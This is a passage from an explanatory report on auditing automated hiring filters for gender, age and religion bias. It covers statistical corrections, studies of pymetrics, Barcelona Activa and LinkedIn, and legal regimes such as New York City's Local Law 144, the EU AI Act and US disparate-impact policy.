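Among hundreds of positions, some will show a gap by chance. To keep such false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It begins with each position's *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The auditor sorts the *m* values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies

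$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

That position counts as significant, and so does every position with a smaller *p*-value. With five positions, the calculation might look like this:

| Order | *p*-value | Limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 | No |

Without any correction, four of the five would count as significant. With the stricter Bonferroni correction, only the first would.

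Bommasani and colleagues flagged positions that failed both this test and the four-fifths rule, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported the characteristic in question. Their most prominent findings concern race, but an appendix gives the results for gender:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions flagged | Share of positions tested | Share of the group's applications sent to flagged positions |
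|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 52.5% | 82 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian applicants | 53.3% | 47 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Women | 55.1% | 17 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Men | 55.7% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The 10.6% for Black applicants is 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, out of 1,746 in total. Before the correction, the count was 136. The longer list could still matter legally, because a regulator may investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others. In the paper, 26% of Black applicants' applications went to flagged positions, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Stanford HAI's summary incorrectly gives the 26% as a share of applicants.

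The results are much better for women. The 17 flagged positions received only 4,825 applications from women, though the gaps were large. If women had been recommended for these positions at the higher rate, another 1,218 of their applications, about one in four, would have passed. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because positions where chance widened the gap are more likely to be flagged.

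When applicants were grouped by both race and gender, Black women had a significantly lower selection rate than the most-selected group at 56 positions, which received 43.8% of all Black women's applications. The same was true of Asian women at 57 positions and White women at only three. An audit that compared women as a whole with men would miss most of these gaps. But these figures are not directly comparable with those for women as a whole, because each group is compared with the combination of race and gender with the highest selection rate. That rate tends to be higher when there are more groups, partly by chance.

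These results may not carry over to other filters. pymetrics adjusts its models before release to limit differences between groups, and the data from its games don't include names, career gaps or attendance at a women's college. A résumé filter without such adjustments could have larger gender gaps.

### Rejected by every employer

When several employers buy filters from the same vendor, an applicant who fails one may be more likely to fail the others. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one employer used, so someone who applied to two employers with the same model could receive the same score twice. More often, the employers' models differed but used the same stored gameplay from the applicant, and models that weight this data similarly will tend to reject the same people.

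Some people would be rejected everywhere even if the decisions had nothing to do with one another. If the positions reject shares *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on of their applicants, the chance of failing all *k* of them is

$$P(\text{rejected everywhere}) = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_k$$

On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. If its decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03), but 10% were. The researchers made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications, more people were rejected from all the positions they applied to than independence would predict.

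Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) were rejected for all of them. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people. 84% of applicants applied only once, so the data can't show what would have happened to them elsewhere.

For comparison, the researchers used the 83,000 invented applications that Kline and colleagues sent to large US companies. The results were close to what independent decisions would produce. Of the invented applicants with 15 applications, 1.9% heard from nobody, compared with a predicted 1.6%.

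This contrast suggests that the shared vendor matters, but it isn't conclusive. Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Recruiters deciding separately could all reject the same weak applicant. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they couldn't separate this kind of agreement from the effect of using one vendor.

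They could, however, check whether some people fail every model. They drew a random sample of 1,000 applicants and obtained results for 939 of them on 495 models. Every one of them passed at least 52. But people don't apply for every kind of job. When the researchers limited each person to models that had also assessed similar applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

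The study doesn't break down these repeated rejections by gender, religion or age. One vendor's models may all mark candidates down for the same proxy for a protected trait, such as a career gap. A woman with a career gap could then get lower scores at one employer after another, and no employer would see the pattern in its own data.

### A public employment agency in Barcelona

The best evidence on gender and age comes from a system in which software and people both filter candidates. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. When an employer submits a vacancy, an analyst at the agency turns it into search terms and filters. A commercial platform called TalentClue returns a list of matching profiles, the analyst makes a shortlist, and the employer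 handles the rest of the hiring process.

Overall, the agency seemed to treat women and men equally. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell separated the jobs by salary and hours:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
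| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men in the lowest-paid and part-time jobs and worse in the others. The vacancies matched to women also had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men. Differences in occupation explain only part of this gap, since it also appeared within 15 of the 20 sectors.

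In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. These two shares are enough to calculate how women's chance of being shortlisted compared with men's:

$$\frac{0.146 / 0.270}{0.854 / 0.730} \approx 0.46$$

In this sector, a woman was less than half as likely as a matched man to reach the shortlist. In healthcare, where most candidates were women, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points instead. Fifteen of the 20 sectors showed no significant change.

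The results for age are harder to interpret. Candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate and those aged 16 to 25 the lowest, possibly because the older candidates had more experience. In that older group, 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women were shortlisted, so the women's rate was just under 0.8 times the men's. The gender gap was smaller at 36 to 45 than at 26 to 35, although Galdón-Clavell describes it as widening with age.

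People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were practically absent from the data. Biased shortlisting alone can't explain this, because rejected candidates would still appear as registered. Either older people hardly ever signed up, someone removed them from the data, or a search setting kept them out. TalentClue lets analysts filter by age and sex, and the agency keeps no record of when they do.

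The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate halved, from about 18% to 9%. If women's and men's rates had both halved, the gap would still have been about 3.3 points, so women's relative chances seem to have improved, though nobody documented a change that would explain it.

The audit also looked at candidates who registered as non-binary or other. Only 3.5% of their 285 entries led to a shortlist, compared with 11.9% for men, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The agency forwarded none of the 285 to an employer, but this is weaker evidence because it forwarded only about 0.5% of entries from Spanish candidates. At that rate, it would have forwarded one or two of the 285, so forwarding none could easily be due to chance.

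### Auditing search engines from outside

Recruiters also use search engines to find candidates who haven't applied. Anyone with a recruiter's account can audit these engines without the operator's cooperation by running searches and recording who appears.

*Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2018), an early study of this kind, collected data on about 855,000 candidates by searching Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder for 35 job titles in 20 US cities. It estimated each candidate's gender and compared the search rankings of men and women with similar visible qualifications.

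Requiring exact matches between men and women would have left less than 1% of the candidates, so the researchers sorted features such as experience into ranges (for example, five to eight years) and matched people within the same ranges. They ran 12 analyses, with and without matching, on the first 100 and the first 1,000 results from each site. Men ranked slightly higher in all 12, and the difference was significant in 11.

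The advantage was small. By the study's estimates, being a man moved a candidate 1% to 5% closer to the top, for instance from 50th place to 48th or 49th. Chen and colleagues also ran controlled experiments and found that the sites did not use inferred gender directly. The difference may therefore have come from something correlated with gender, such as how men and women describe their jobs. The search engines have probably changed a great deal since then.

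In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches on LinkedIn's recruiting tool, using a paid basic recruiter account and without asking LinkedIn for permission. In nearly every detailed job search they analyzed, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 results than of the whole list. The gap had almost disappeared by about the 75th to 100th result, but a recruiter who reads only the first page would still see disproportionately few women.

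LinkedIn reported in 2019 that it reorders results to keep each gender's share near the top close to its share overall. Its measure, called skew, is

$$\text{skew} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{group's share of the top results}}{\text{group's share of all results}}\right)$$

If women make up 40% of all results but only 32% of the top 25 (eight people), their skew is ln(0.32 / 0.40) ≈ −0.22. LinkedIn's published average for whichever gender was worse off was −0.011 in the top 100, which is close to perfect balance. Behzad and colleagues found significantly larger shortfalls at the end of each of the first four pages.

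Because this measure always uses the figure for the worse-off gender, even a random order would give a negative number in a short list. The pattern in the first 25 results is more convincing, because women were at a disadvantage in nearly every search, which a random order would not produce. It still doesn't establish that LinkedIn ranks equally qualified women lower, since the researchers did not match candidates on qualifications.

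The audit also repeated searches over five days. Among candidates who appeared in the top 25 or top 50 on the first day, women were about seven percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of that group later. The audit can't show whether they had found jobs or the ranking had changed.

### Who sees the job advertisement

A filter can only screen people who apply, and software also influences who applies. Fabris and colleagues note that biased decisions early in hiring leave some groups misrepresented in the data for later stages. If a website shows an engineering job mostly to men, the shortlist would still be mostly male even if the employer's filter treated every applicant fairly.

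In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn created pairs of invented profiles on four Chinese job boards that differed only in gender. The jobs recommended to women paid about 0.2% less and asked for slightly less experience. The wording differed much more, so an audit of pay alone would have missed most of the difference. Among jobs recommended to only one profile in a pair, those recommended to women contained 0.58 standard deviations more stereotypically female language. This happened mainly because the software used the declared gender directly when matching people to jobs.

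Two European equality bodies have ruled on how Facebook distributes job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness tested the distribution in six countries, including the Netherlands and France. According to the broadcaster KVIA, advertisements for mechanics went mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, had indirectly discriminated by gender. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

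The Dutch institute accepted that Global Witness's tests established a presumption of indirect discrimination, as the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira explains in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Meta then had to show that its system did not discriminate, and the institute found that Meta had failed to do so. The institute did not need to see the algorithm to reach this finding. The applicants suing Workday are in a weaker position because they still have to find data that show a disparity.

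On October 10, 2025, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, similarly found that Meta's system treated Facebook users differently by gender and that this was indirect discrimination. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

### When gender, age or religion is missing

The pymetrics records don't include gender for about half of the applicants, partly because each employer decided whether the vendor could ask about it. Some employers may therefore be almost absent from the results, so nobody can tell whether their filters were better or worse than the rest.

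The missing people can change the conclusion. Imagine that an employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants but knows the gender of only half of each:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender recorded | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 1.00 |
| Gender missing | 300 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 0.50 |
| *Everyone* | *600 of 1,000* | *450 of 1,000* | *0.75* |

The employer would find perfect equality in its records, even though the filter fails the four-fifths test. This could happen if women who expected discrimination were less likely to state their gender and also had features the filter marked down, such as career gaps. Missing data can also exaggerate a gap. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted, mainly because they had to leave out positions where too few people reported their race.

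The Barcelona audit leaves it unclear how much gender data is missing. It states that 24% of records lack gender, but it also counts more than 240,000 entries each for women and men. Those counts would leave less than 4% of the 497,000 entries without a gender. Either the two figures describe different sets of records or one of them is wrong.

When gender is missing from hiring data, auditors can infer it from first names. Behzad and colleagues did this with US baby-name records, using commercial services for names not in the records. In 95% of cases, their labels matched those that two of the researchers had assigned manually from full names and photographs. Random errors at that rate only slightly reduce the measured gap between men and women. If a filter passes 60% of men and 40% of women, and 5% of each group is mislabeled, the measured rates are 59% and 41%, and the ratio of women's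 to men's pass rates rises from 0.67 to 0.69.

Larger labeling errors can hide a disparity. For race, the same researchers' labels agreed with manual ones only 72% of the time, even with two categories. If 28% of the labels in the gender example were wrong, the measured rates would be 54.4% and 45.6%, and the ratio would be 0.84, so the filter would appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The effect of errors that are not random is harder to predict, for instance if the method often mistakes the gender of people with names from one language.

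First names indicate age and religion less reliably than they indicate gender. Auditors can use graduation years to estimate some missing ages, but employers outside places such as Northern Ireland may have no usable records of religion.

### Unequal rates or unequal qualifications?

Even complete records can leave the cause of a gap open. In this example, a filter gives a large advantage to people who have managed others:

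| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have management experience | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 | 1.00 |
| Have none | 20 of 100 | 30 of 150 | 1.00 |
| *Everyone* | *100 of 200* | *70 of 200* | *0.70* |

Men and women with the same management experience do equally well. The overall gap exists because twice as many men as women have been managers. As with career gaps, whether the employer can justify the rule on management experience depends on the job.

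Even if the job does require management skills, earlier employers may have passed over women who had them. An auditor who compares only people with equal experience would then remove the effect of past discrimination from the figures and report that the filter is fair.

In the Barcelona data, candidates with more education were shortlisted about 40% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women made up about 60% of the candidates in several of the more educated groups. Comparing women and men with the same education would remove this source of inequality from the results, but it wouldn't show whether analysts or employers had good reason to avoid overqualified people. Galdón-Clavell had no data on candidates' skills or work experience and could not separate the effects of the candidates, the software and the analysts.

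An auditor with access to the filter can narrow down the causes of a gender gap by running a matched-résumé test on the real applications. If changing only the signs of gender removes the gap, the filter was reacting to those signs. If the gap remains, the auditor can change other features one at a time, such as a career break or a management title, to find out which ones contribute to it.

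## Bias audits required by law

Outsiders seldom see the records that an outcome audit needs. New York City addressed this with Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited every year and to publish the results. The audits must compare applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or religion. Other governments have mostly imposed different requirements, such as notices to applicants or assessments by the developer. The US federal government has been retreating from disparate impact, the legal idea behind the calculations in New York's audits.

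### Which tools New York's law covers

New York City passed the law in November 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. It applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in screening people for jobs or promotions.

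The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows both parts of this definition. For a tool to qualify, a computer must have chosen at least some of its inputs or their weights. The employer must also rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

An employer that gives a filter's score 40% of the weight, and experience and a work sample 30% each, needs an audit. If it lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, it no longer needs one, although the filter scores everyone as before. Applicants can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether the law applies to their application.

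A fixed rule that a person wrote also seems to fall outside the definition, so the age limit alleged at iTutorGroup would probably not have needed an audit, and neither would a knockout question about Saturday work. The law doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank for people who haven't applied for a specific job, either.

The auditor must be independent. This rules out anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. A vendor can commission an audit for its customers to use, but each employer remains responsible for making sure a valid audit exists.

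Before using the tool, the employer must post the date of the latest audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. These applicants can ask for another selection process, but this law doesn't oblige the employer to offer one.

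An employer can comply with Local Law 144 while publishing a very low ratio, because the law requires no particular action in response to the results. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a published ratio could help someone sue under them. The penalty for breaking Local Law 144 itself is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation.

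Audits must cover the groups listed in a federal workforce report, which are based on sex, race and ethnicity. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research which found that industry lobbying influenced both the definition of a covered tool and the omission of characteristics such as age. A complete and accurate audit could therefore miss a filter that rejected every applicant over 60.

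### A score above the median

For a filter that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios. In one of the city's examples, 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women pass, so women's impact ratio is 0.98. The auditor must repeat the calculation for race or ethnicity, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women.

A filter that only produces scores has no selection rate, because the employer decides later how high a score is good enough. The rules use a "scoring rate" instead, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants:

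$$\text{scoring rate} = \frac{\text{members of the group who score above the overall median}}{\text{all members of the group}}$$

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and 120 of the men and 30 of the women score above the median. The scoring rates are 60% and 30%, so women's impact ratio is 0.50. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so the table adds two cutoffs that an employer might use with the same scores.

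| Who passes | Men | Women | Men's rate | Women's rate | Women's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 applicants | 28 | 2 | 14% | 2% | 0.14 |
| Top 150 (above the median) | 120 | 30 | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Top 270 applicants | 190 | 80 | 95% | 80% | 0.84 |

The published ratio of 0.50 greatly understates the gap if the employer shortlists 30 people, but overstates it, at least as measured by the four-fifths rule, if the employer rejects only the bottom 30.

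The median can also hide a gap completely. If 100 of the men and 50 of the women had scored above it, the published ratio would be 1.00, but the top 30 could still be 28 men and two women. This would happen if the women's scores were clustered near the middle and the men's were more spread out.

Using the median lets an auditor combine data from employers with different cutoffs. But each employer screens applicants at its own cutoff, so the audit should also report the ratio at that cutoff. The city's requirements are a minimum, so an auditor can add this figure.

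The rules don't require a test of statistical significance for each ratio. In the city's example of a "culture fit" score, three of 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives them a ratio of 0.33. One more score above the median would have raised it to 0.44. Four Pacific Islander men make up one of the groups tied for the highest rate, which is the rate used to calculate every group's ratio. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men are 2.4% of the 168 people in the example.

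### What the published figures leave out

The audit must report how many applicants are of unknown sex or race, but it excludes them from the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all of these applicants belonged to one group, then calculating that group's lowest and highest possible selection rates.

The same method works on the city's first example, which leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all of them were women, women's selection rate would lie in this range:

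$$\frac{555}{1{,}181 + 250} \approx 0.39 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{555 + 250}{1{,}181 + 250} \approx 0.56$$

Dividing by the men's rate of 0.48 gives a ratio between 0.81 and 1.17, compared with the published 0.98. With 500 missing applicants instead of 250, the lowest possible ratio would be 0.69.

These are extreme cases, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group and all be rejected. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to real audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Some audits lacked demographic data for more applicants than they included.

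The city doesn't allow auditors to fill these gaps by guessing gender from first names, as the LinkedIn audit did. This ban avoids errors that could hide a disparity, especially by race, but it makes the audit depend on who chose to answer the question.

Auditors must normally use records of the tool's past decisions. They can combine records from several employers, even ones hiring for different kinds of jobs, and this mixing can hide or create a gap between groups. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a combined audit only if it contributed its own data. But there is no minimum contribution, and readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same analyses.

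If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data," for which the city has set no standards. A good matched-résumé test could be more informative than a small set of records. But Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that generated its applicants' scores with a random-number function, so its results showed nothing about how the filter treats people. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

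Much therefore depends on the auditor. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), point out that the rules don't specify how auditors gain access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells software for these audits, say in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) that other cities writing similar laws should consider areas including demographic coverage, the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data.

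### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as job seekers would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
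| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| *All* | *391* | *18* | *13* |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents, but the other 380 were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, or may have decided that a recruiter's judgment counted for more than the score. Others may have emailed their notices, which the students would not have received because they didn't apply for the jobs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

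The students also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs to comply with the law. The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it doesn't represent retail or warehouse work well.

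Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the rule. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that removed an audit with two low ratios from its website, although they could not determine why.

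An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad audit result. By one estimate, ignoring the law costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. The interviews are consistent with this motive, but the published audits alone aren't enough to tell how many went unpublished.

Gerchick and colleagues later searched for over a year and found more audits. Their collection, which runs to early November 2024, has 116 audits in 44 reports, with each audit covering one tool and position. It covers only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They could find a 2024 follow-up report for just 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tool.

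In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the small share of low ratios in the earlier study, because a single audit can contain more than a dozen ratios and is counted here if even one of them is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and gender together, which involve more and smaller groups. None came from comparing all women with all men.

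The absence of low ratios for gender is mildly reassuring about overall differences between men and women, but less so about shortlists, because audits of scoring tools report the ratio at the median score. It provides no evidence about discrimination by age or religion.

### Enforcement and what the city has changed

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 through June 2025 was "ineffective." DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the department that enforces the law.

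The department reviewed the public postings of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations of the audit and publication rules, though these did not establish that any filter discriminated. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so its reviews of other companies may have missed problems too.

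Relying on complaints would be difficult even with a working hotline, because rejected applicants rarely know whether software scored them.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, the department promised to route complaints correctly, train its staff, write procedures for handling cases and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. A demonstration could help establish whether the law covers a tool, which a search of the employer's website can't do.

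The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In the fall of 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

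These changes make enforcement more likely, but they don't fix the calculations. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still refers to the 2021 law and the existing rule. Better enforcement would produce more audits by sex and race, but they would use the same median, and the rules would still allow data to be pooled.

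### What other states require

California, Illinois and the European Union cover more characteristics than New York City but don't require employers to publish impact ratios.

| Law | Independent bias audit required? | Ratios published? | Covers age and religion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, every year | Yes | No |
| California's 2025 regulations | No | No | Yes |
| Illinois's 2026 amendments | No | No | Yes |
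| EU AI Act, hiring systems | No, the developer can assess itself | No | Yes |

California's regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, apply the state's ban on job discrimination to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years, which could help an applicant who later asks a court for the data. Testing for bias is voluntary, but a court can consider how thorough and recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. This gives employers a reason to test for age and religion as well as gender. But an employer may struggle to use those tests in its defense if it also wants to keep them confidential, as Workday did.

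Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to require notice about AI and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment. The changes took effect on January 1, 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The amendments also forbid using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. Laws rarely name a specific proxy, and a filter could still learn something similar from the length of an applicant's commute.

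Colorado went further in 2024, passing a law that required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Employers would have had to assess the effects of their hiring tools every year. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026, and in May 2026 replaced the law with a narrower one due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law relies more on notices, explanations and human review, which help a person challenge one decision but are less likely to reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants.

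### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its developers must manage risks, document how the system works and examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination forbidden by EU law, including discrimination by gender, religion and age. Developers of hiring systems can check their own compliance, so the Act, unlike New York's law, doesn't require an independent auditor.

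Employers that use these systems have separate duties. They must assign trained people to oversee the systems, keep the automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using them. The logs could be useful in an outcome audit, but only if someone can link the decisions in them to applicants' gender, religion or age.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date for hiring systems to December 2, 2027. Until then, employers are still bound by the EU's older laws on discrimination and data protection, which already apply to software.

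### When an auditor may use data about religion

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of information, which include religious belief, ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. An employer needs a legal basis and a legitimate purpose to use an applicant's gender or date of birth, and may not use the applicant's religion unless a specific exception applies.

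Explicit consent is one exception, but it is a doubtful basis for using job applicants' data in an audit, because applicants may fear that refusing will hurt their chances. Guessing religion from names doesn't avoid the restriction, since the EU's highest court has held that information that indirectly reveals a special category can receive the same protection.

The AI Act adds a narrow exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, avoid passing it to others, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The Commission's 2025 proposal would also extend this permission to organizations that use AI systems.

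Because developers must try other data first, a matched-résumé test will often be the easier place to start. It can vary the religion of an invented applicant without collecting anyone's real beliefs. But it can't measure how many real Muslims or Jews a filter rejects because of a scheduling rule. An outcome audit could, so a developer running one would have a stronger argument for needing the sensitive data.

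The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 has an exception for monitoring equal opportunity. The exception covers data on religious belief, ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but employers may not use the data to make decisions about the individuals. The exception makes it easier for British employers to ask applicants about religion on a separate monitoring form and compare selection rates between religious groups.

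The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred gender and ethnicity from a candidate's name or application instead of collecting this information directly. The regulator considered these inferences too inaccurate to monitor bias effectively, and found that companies often made them without a legal basis or the candidate's knowledge.

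The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part. Unlike New York's auditors, it looked at how the tools worked and what data they collected, which makes its audit better at finding a filter setting that excludes women. But the audit didn't produce selection rates, so it can't show how many women any tool rejected. Participation was voluntary, so the worst companies may not have taken part.

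### The US federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order required agencies to give such cases low priority and to review those already under way. By the end of September 2025, the EEOC was closing complaints that rested only on disparate impact, leaving the workers who filed them to bring their own lawsuits. It had removed its guidance on AI and hiring from its website in January.

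The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in its 2026 opinion, arguing that disparate-impact liability under Title VII is unconstitutional. Such opinions guide federal agencies but don't bind judges. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so only Congress or the courts can remove it.

Opponents of disparate-impact law argue that it pushes employers toward the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. An employer that fears a low impact ratio may adjust its decisions until the ratio looks acceptable, treating some applicants differently because of their group. Opponents often cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about race. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black ones, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful disparate treatment. In a separate opinion, Justice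 Scalia warned that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law was compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

They also object that unequal rates are poor evidence of discrimination, because groups can differ in training, experience and the jobs they apply for. The management-experience example shows that this statistical warning is sound, but the business necessity defense already addresses much of it.

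Supporters argue that without disparate impact liability, employers could keep using needless barriers as long as nobody could prove a bad motive. This problem is especially serious with a learned filter, because if a model gives lower scores to people with career gaps, there may be no person whose intentions a court could examine. Removing a useless rule about career gaps holds every applicant to the same standard, unlike adjusting results by gender. The constitutional objection to removing such a rule is therefore weaker than the objection to choosing applicants to reach a target ratio.

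The objection is even weaker for age. The Constitution restricts government distinctions by race most strictly and distinctions by gender somewhat less, but it allows distinctions by age if they have a rational basis. The Justice Department's opinion also concerns Title VII, not the ADEA. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, though an employer can defeat one by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

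The federal retreat leaves private cases such as *Mobley v. Workday* in place, along with state and city laws. Even if the EEOC rescinds the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, New York's auditors will still have to calculate impact ratios, because the city's own rules define the ratio. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court, and he singled out Colorado's original ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism.

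## Which remedies work when tested

New York's law can force an employer to publish a low impact ratio, but it doesn't specify how to raise it. Deleting names from a résumé leaves many other signs of gender, and instructing a model to be fair can fail when the prompt is more realistic. Altering a language model internally, or choosing among several versions of a filter, has worked better in tests, though neither guarantees equal results for a particular job. Much of this research concerns race, and very little covers religion or age.

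### Removing names and other details

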